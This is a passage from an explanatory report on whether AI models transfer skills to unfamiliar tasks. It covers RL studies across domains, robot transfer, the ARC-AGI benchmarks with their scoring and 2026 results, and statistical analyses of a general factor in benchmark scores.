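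Later work has made the advantage of RL look less general. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 on identical mathematics data, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. RL consistently improved mathematics but could still cause forgetting in other domains. Supervised fine-tuning produced some useful transfer in Qwen3, along with widespread forgetting, and made Gemma-3 worse on every test outside mathematics.

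RL can also teach models to use a tool, a skill that applies to many subjects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models on mathematics problems while letting them write and run Python code. On three broader tests, the trained models averaged 53.2% at 7 billion parameters and 62.0% at 32 billion, compared with 44.7% and 51.8% for models without the tool. Giving the tool to those models with no training reduced their scores to 38.7% and 46.6%, so access to Python alone did not produce the gain. The trained models apparently learned when and how to use it. However, one of the broader tests, TheoremQA, is partly mathematical.

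### Training in several domains

A developer who wants a broadly capable model would train it on more than one domain, and Yang and colleagues found that the order of training can matter a great deal. Models trained on only mathematics or only science scored 83% and 38% in their respective subjects. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, so learning mathematics second lowered the science score by about a third compared with training on science alone.

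When models trained on three domains in sequence, the order science, mathematics, logic gave the lowest average score, 56%, while logic, mathematics, science gave 70%. Mixing all three from the start gave the highest average, 72%, and raised the logic score to 95%, compared with 88% for a model trained only on logic. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of their six domains matched or beat training on each one separately.

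Other experiments found that mixing domains in training can worsen results. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that joint training fell clearly short of separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly short in code. Cheng and colleagues did not include chat or instruction following, which may conflict with mathematics more than science does. A mixture that helps overall can still reduce accuracy on some problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained in several domains with one trained only on mathematics, using 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The broader training improved accuracy on 16 problems and reduced it on 11.

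Larger models do not clearly transfer better. *One Step, One Lead* found that reducing interference still helped in a model with 30 billion parameters, where its method beat the best existing one by 5.7%. When Hu and colleagues compared small and large versions of the same open models, the larger versions gained more in their training domains without a matching gain in other domains.

### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

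Most of these studies used a form of RL called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can only build on correct answers the model already produces occasionally, which is one reason to think that RL mainly draws out existing abilities.

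Researchers test this idea with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, of about 92%. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 59 percentage points, but pass@256 can rise by only about 8. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to conclude that RL-trained models remain bounded by what their base models can already do, because the base models could match or beat them with enough attempts.

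Mathematics provides strong evidence for this view. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which random or deliberately incorrect rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models, though they helped other model families much less. Such rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code almost as much as RL on mathematics did. High scores in the mathematics column of a transfer matrix may therefore come from RL easily releasing what pretraining taught, with little skill passing between domains.

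The results differ on less familiar tasks. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues' RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model once both had 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, both RL-trained models solved problems that their base models did not solve within the attempts allowed. They also found that changing how randomly a model chooses its words alters pass@k at large k, so pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

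A model might also gain abilities by combining skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned through RL to combine skills in ways they had not seen. The models then used this ability in new settings. Similarly, a bookkeeper who can convert currencies and calculate depreciation may still need practice before she can depreciate a machine bought in a foreign currency.

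Researchers disagree about how much practice a model needs at combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave a model chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL extended the ability to chains of three to five parts when supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but it brought no improvement when fine-tuning had included only single problems, even though the model could do every part. The advantage formula suggests a reason, since a model that never completes a chain never gets a reward for one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on separate skills was not enough to teach models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to combine them. This agrees with the small gains that Sun and colleagues reported.

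Models trained on combinations of problems or operations can often handle larger combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems joined into one, then tested them on three-part problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% after this training, compared with 58.5% after RL on the original problems. At 4 billion parameters, the scores were 69.4% and 40.3%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the order of operations in solutions to Countdown. After RL, their models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange calculations in patterns they had not practised. Patterns that split the work evenly were easier than those with one long chain.

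A model can also get past its limits with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then used RL to consolidate what it had learned. This raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, the experiment does not show that RL alone can discover it.

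The two positions therefore conflict less than they first appear to. RL makes existing skills more reliable and can teach a model to combine them, especially if its training includes some combinations. There is much less evidence that it produces unfamiliar strategies. *Primitives and Paths* cites a study by Qin and colleagues in which RL mainly helped models carry out solutions to problems they already knew how to approach, while weak planning held them back on more novel ones. Better execution is valuable in routine work, where reliability is often the obstacle, but it would not prepare a model for a job that requires a new method.

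### Robots in unfamiliar bodies and rooms

Physical skills add another difficulty, because robots with different arms, grippers and cameras may need different movements to do the same task. A command that closes one robot's hand around a cup may make another robot knock it over. Many recent systems start from a model pretrained on images and text, then learn to produce movement commands from recordings of robots at work.

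*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration of 21 institutions, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. One experiment tested a Google robot on skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in its own. A model trained without the pooled recordings succeeded 27% of the time, and one trained with them 76%. Leaving out that other robot's recordings reduced success to 43%. That drop is good evidence that skills transferred between the robots. The pooled recordings barely changed the Google robot's success with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, which was 62% without them and 61% with them.

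In *π0.5* (2025), the American robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, together with a much larger amount of material from other robots and the web. The robots then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. As the number of training homes approached 100, performance in new homes came close to that of a model trained on data from the test homes. Removing the data from other kinds of robot made the results significantly worse.

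In the new homes, the robots still tidied and cleaned, which they had practised elsewhere. The experiment tested whether they could do familiar tasks in a new place. It did not test whether learning to clean helps a robot do a different kind of task, such as repairing a boiler.

### What these experiments cannot show about the largest models

The language models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Their results, like those of Sun and colleagues, are a poor guide to the largest systems, whose developers rarely publish results that separate the effects of training in different domains. Transfer might be stronger at that scale, because larger and more varied training gives a model more skills to combine.

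The design would not work on a finished commercial model either. Hu and colleagues point out that training on a mixture of domains makes it hard to measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar ones. If a developer has trained a model on mathematics, programming, law, medicine and accounting, a test in any of those subjects belongs on the diagonal of the matrix. An outside tester needs either a full list of the training domains or a task the developer could not have prepared for to find a cell off the diagonal.

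## Benchmarks built from tasks no model has seen

Testers have to invent a task and keep it secret to ensure that no developer could have prepared for it. The best-known attempt is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Such tests are useful for finding gaps in what models can do. But because the designers look for tasks that models do badly, a low score doesn't show how a model would do on unfamiliar tasks in general.

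### How the grid puzzles work

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts. Here is a simplified example, with numbers for colours, 0 for the background and slashes between rows:

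| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 0 0 / 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 / 0 2 0 / 0 2 0 |
| Second example | 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 / 3 0 0 / 3 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 4 | ? |

The coloured cell fills its column, so the answer is 0 0 4 / 0 0 4 / 0 0 4. The first example alone would also fit the rule "fill the middle column", but the second does not. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and most rules are harder to see.

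Every ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing the answer to one doesn't help with the next. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting small numbers, which children typically acquire before age four. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

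### How models caught up on the first two versions

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models brought little improvement. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which means fine-tuning a model on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were then the first general-purpose models to make real progress.

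The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles require more steps and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without extended reasoning and single-digit scores for reasoning systems, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. Later that year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, raised this to 54% at $31 per puzzle. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90% on both versions.

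The Foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. The test puzzles were secret, but they resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model invent more puzzles of the same type and solve them. A program could then check the solutions, and the developer could train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, most secret puzzles would be close to something in the training data, even if none had leaked.

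The Foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI puzzles assign to those numbers. The model had clearly trained on ARC-AGI material, but this is weak evidence of deliberate, large-scale practice. Hundreds of the puzzles had been public since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. The Foundation accepts that the training may have been incidental.

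Small specialised models show how much practice alone can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. Narrow training therefore succeeded on a test designed to resist it, but the skill transferred poorly to harder puzzles in the same format. Some puzzles can be solved without prior training, however. CompressARC, a system with 76,000 parameters that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts from scratch on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

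### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games, which the Foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the controls do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

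*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20, one of the public games. On the first level, the player must discover that one object changes the shape of a key and that the right shape opens the exit. The second level adds items that restore the player's limited supply of moves, and in the third, the key's colour also matters. By the last level, the player can see only part of the board. Since later levels build on earlier ones, each game also tests transfer from one level to the next.

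To make the games unfamiliar, the Foundation left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". The designers also tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each game needed a 300-line program and a single 300-line program could solve both, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical measure related to the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula. It compares the new games only with each other, so people still have to judge whether a game resembles existing video games.

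Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations. The 110 private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. It keeps the other 55 for a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, where entries run offline. The leading commercial models can't run there, so their scores come from the less secure set.

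Other test makers are turning to secret tasks. In October 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, adopted a version with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the scores of Chinese open models immediately fell by tens of percent. Those models may have relied more on familiar tasks, but the drop can't be attributed to secrecy alone because the new tasks were also ambiguous.

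### The human baseline

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule, and a game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers failed.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If five people finished, the baseline is the third-lowest count. It excludes people who gave up, so an average visitor to the testing centre would probably score below 100%.

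ARC-AGI-3's scoring rules have changed since its launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the March version, which used the second-best of the ten human players as the baseline and gave no credit for beating it. The April 2026 version uses a less demanding baseline and gives some extra credit for beating it. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two versions.

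### Scoring by squared efficiency

For each completed level, the score compares the human baseline, h, with the number of actions the agent took, a:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Only actions that affect the game count, so the agent can reason or run code for any length of time. Each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

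Suppose a game has five levels (real ones have at least six), and an agent fails the last one:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 40 | Failed | 0 | 0 |

The agent scores 5.5 out of 15, or 36.7%, despite completing four of the five levels. Without squaring, it would score 46.7%. Its score is capped at 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays those four levels. The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15 and allows about 132%. The discrepancy matters only when a model beats the baseline on some levels and falls short on others.

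The Foundation penalises extra actions so heavily because an agent can complete many levels without understanding them. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that, without any learning, maps every position it reaches and works through the untested actions. In long runs on the six games of an early preview, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels. An agent built on GPT-4.1 solved five levels in the three private preview games, one fewer than an agent that pressed buttons at random. Under the current rules, an agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 would get nothing for the level, because the Foundation stops each attempt at five times the human number. Without that cutoff, the agent would get 1%.

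### How much help the harness gives

At launch, the Foundation gave every commercial model the same short prompt and no tools. It argued that a generally intelligent system should not need special software for each new task, since people can play the games without any. To show how much human knowledge built into a harness can help, the Foundation put as much as possible into one, which it called the Human Intelligence Harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its score on the public games as 95.3%. OpenClaw, a harness that the Foundation adapted to give a model memory and let it run code, scored 5.2%.

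Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write Python code to search and analyse its record of earlier moves. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The Foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The example only partly supports this, because the harness apparently helped with at least one game its builders had not seen, TR87. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, they worked from three other games and did not have access to the rest of the public set at the time.

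By September 2026, the Foundation was reporting scores with two general-purpose harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines by what they preserve between moves. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

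### The scores in 2026

Scores on the private games rose quickly during 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Squaring makes this progress look more sudden than it was. If a model completed every level at the same efficiency, a score of 7.8% would mean using about 3.6 times as many actions as people, and 30.16% would mean about 1.8 times as many. Halving the number of actions would account for the whole rise. In practice, the weaker models also failed many levels. Completing a level just within the five-fold limit earns about 4%, so a score of 0.50% means Opus 4.6 completed almost no levels.

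ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives Astra's results at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Neither harness includes instructions on how to play, so the difference between the columns must come from how much of its earlier reasoning the model can keep. More reasoning helps a great deal when the model has to work things out again after each move, but hardly at all when it can build on its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from the Provider Adapter runs, since a player that efficient would score well above 62.7%.

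The Standard score is better for comparing models because its harness treats every company's model the same way. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can learn in normal use, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Neither score shows that Astra retains anything once a game is over.

### Seeing the board, modelling it and planning

A model could fail one of these games because it misreads the board, misunderstands the rules or plans badly. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that the main obstacle is reading the board. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the first level of ls20 as a grid of 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. When it saw the same board as a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. It needed six when it also had a description of the layout and could write code, compared with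 about 10 for people. Banwait ran this comparison only once, so it doesn't show how often the format makes such a large difference.

The Foundation had cited Opus 4.6's 97.1% on TR87 as evidence that perception was not what limited models. But the Duke harness let the model analyse the grid with code instead of judging the layout unaided from thousands of numbers. Both findings are consistent with a model that reads raw grids poorly but plans well once something else extracts the layout.

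Banwait then built an agent with a program that describes the board to the model. On 23 games he had not used in developing it, the program described the geometry with 100% accuracy but guessed the purpose of objects correctly only 6% to 50% of the time. Shapes and enclosed areas work the same way in every game, but an agent has to discover an object's purpose by experiment. The agent scored 59.4% on the public games and 16.53 on the hidden Kaggle games. This gap does not measure failed transfer alone, because the hidden games are harder, the scores use different formulas, and the Kaggle run had to finish within nine hours on a single graphics processor.

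Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, focused on how an agent works out the rules. Their harness, also called Schema, has the model proceed in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports any wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches its goal, without using any actions in the game.
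4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, a programming harness that already let it keep notes and run code. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The complete harness scored 72.9%, a version that described the rules in prose scored 58.8%, and one that did not stop at wrong predictions scored 52.4%. In one game, the agent without that check assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign of a problem, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

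Zeng and colleagues conclude that the best models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. Their result is evidence of transfer, because the models used programming skills to work out games unrelated to software. Schema contains human advice on how to investigate a game, but no facts about any particular game.

Stronger models seem to need less of this advice. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), four agents played the public games with different instructions for recording the rules. All four could run code, but one had to keep only a written description of the rules. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the agent that had to write a program and check it against past moves always did best, sometimes narrowly. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the agent with only a written description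 completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov warns that Sol came out after the games were published, so these results may not hold for unseen games.

Rodionov also cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models sometimes identified an action's effect but failed to infer the general rule, or completed an early level without learning anything that helped with the next. They also sometimes treated an unfamiliar game like a familiar one, a case of negative transfer.

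### Other unfamiliar games

Zeng and colleagues also used two tests in which the player must discover the rules. DiG-bench, published in August 2026, consists of text games whose boards are short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. Players lose lives for wrong answers. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt, while the best model in the original tests won 71.4%. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games without Schema and all 21 with it. At medium effort, it won 11 without Schema and 19 with it. In MazeBench, players explore a maze and collect gems over tens of thousands of moves. With Schema, Astra matched the median of the 50 best human players.

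Commercial video games are another kind of test. In November 2025, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and following a user's instructions. The company trained it in some games and tested it in others, including ASKA, a survival game about Vikings. Unlike agents in ARC-AGI-3, SIMA 2 receives instructions, so the test measures whether it can do a known kind of job in an unfamiliar world. Survival games share many conventions, such as gathering wood to build things, and SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, whose training data may include guides to the test games. Success would therefore be closer to near transfer than far transfer.

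### General learning or preparation?

Astra's near-perfect score could mean that it learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. It played private games whose mechanics differ from the public ones, and its harness contained no strategies. A player that relied on trial and error could not have used so few actions. ARC Prize observed that Astra described each game as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the board, as one would expect from a system that works out rules as it plays.

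Alternatively, OpenAI may have prepared Astra for this kind of game. The Foundation published three games in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026, six months before Astra's release that September. In that time, developers could have generated thousands of similar games and used them to train a model to explore grids, test buttons and look for goals. Astra would still have had to learn the rules of each private game, but its success would not count as developer-aware generalisation because OpenAI would have taught it how to approach such games. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release scored at most 30% without special harnesses. This is consistent with preparation, but those models were also less capable in other ways.

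Scores on the public games cannot establish whether a model can transfer what it has learned to novel tasks. Agno's *arc agi arcade* reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had written. Agno sells the agent software it tested. If the notes covered the same games, the result shows how much a model gains from knowing a game in advance.

DiG-bench is better evidence because its games look nothing like coloured grids and came out only a month before Astra, which left OpenAI little time to train on them. Astra's 19 wins suggest that its skill extends beyond the ARC-AGI-3 format. But OpenAI may have trained Astra on a wide range of interactive puzzles, which would help with both tests. Only OpenAI could train the comparison model needed to check whether this explains the results.

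Even on the more favourable reading, these games are an easy setting for learning by experiment. The rules are fixed, moves take little effort, and the player knows immediately when a level is complete. By contrast, an accountant with an unfamiliar ledger may not find out for months that she has misunderstood it.

The Foundation plans to keep changing the task. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) reports that work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun by March 2026 and that a fifth version was planned. In April, OnPage News' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported that the Foundation was hiring an engineer to lead the fourth. A new version will be most informative in its first months, before developers have had time to train for it, and that period is getting shorter. General-purpose models took about five years to make real progress on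 ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to over 90% in little more than a year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in six months.

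## Statistical studies of scores across many tests

ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench each test one kind of unfamiliar task. Statistical studies instead use the many scores that developers and independent testers publish for ordinary benchmarks. If what a model learns in mathematics also helps it with law and programming, models that do well in one subject should do well in the others. Scores on different tests correlate strongly, but transfer is only one possible cause.

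### How one number can summarise many tests

Suppose four models take four tests and get these percentages:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Accounting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 16 | 24 | 26 | 14 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 22 | 38 | 52 | 48 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 48 | 52 | 78 | 62 | 60 |
| Model 4 | 74 | 86 | 84 | 76 | 80 |

The models rank in the same order on every test, so a model's average predicts its individual scores fairly well. Model 3's average is 10 points above the average for all four models. Adding 10 points to the average law score of 60 gives a prediction of 70, and Model 3 scored 78.

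Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Here that sum weights the four tests equally and accounts for 94% of the variation. A second component accounts for another 5% and separates Models 1 and 4, which are relatively good at mathematics and programming, from Models 2 and 3, which are relatively good at law and accounting. If the models were specialists, so that the best at mathematics was the worst at law, no single number would summarise the table well. Factor analysis is a related method that is meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each one, including random error.

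In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, which he attributed to a general intelligence he called *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variation explained by a general factor at 40% to 50%.

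Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates this well-established statistical pattern from the theory that a single mental capacity produces it. Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities strengthen one another as a person develops, which would be a form of transfer.

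### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor was stronger than it is in people, partly because some of the tests were very similar. For example, three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. No test covered spatial ability.

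*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in its data. The first was close to an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

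In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI analysed a more varied set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It found one large component and a much weaker second one of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

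Two studies from 2026 also found a dominant first factor. Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 models on five well-known tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used a larger sample.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
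| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages depend on which models and tests the researchers chose, so they are not fixed properties of language models. Krakauer's five tests cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. Epoch AI's benchmarks also include video, spatial reasoning and office work, but Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to sets of tests that leave out relevant abilities.

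Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including old and new models together raises the correlations. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but not most of it.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those released in the next six months. This is weak evidence because each figure comes from only seven models. The first period was also about twice as long, so general progress had more time to raise the correlations.

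Krakauer also concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because many correlations turned negative once he removed the general factor. But removing a component that weights five tests almost equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whether or not there are trade-offs, and his average was −0.24.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Two models can be hard to compare if they have never taken the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by using other models that link the tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They start from this formula:

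score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula would predict scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

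The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and the accuracy of its predictions partly tests that assumption. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Its errors formed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Google's Gemini models doing the opposite. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some domains, so a model can have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155.

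In the 2025 analysis, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Ho and colleagues advise caution about such changes because their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. However, time horizons also appear to have started growing faster in 2024.

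The index rose because models improved on many benchmarks at once, but its formula includes nothing about training, so it can't show how much of the improvement on one benchmark came from training for another. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues say probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. If developers train for the included benchmarks, the index will overstate what their models can do elsewhere.

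### Three explanations for the same correlation

Four companies could each sell a product made of four models that share no training data or weights, one for each subject in the table of Models 1 to 4. If the first company spent very little on each of its models and the fourth spent heavily on all of them, their products could get exactly the scores in that table. One component would then account for 94% of the variation, although nothing learned in one subject had helped in another.

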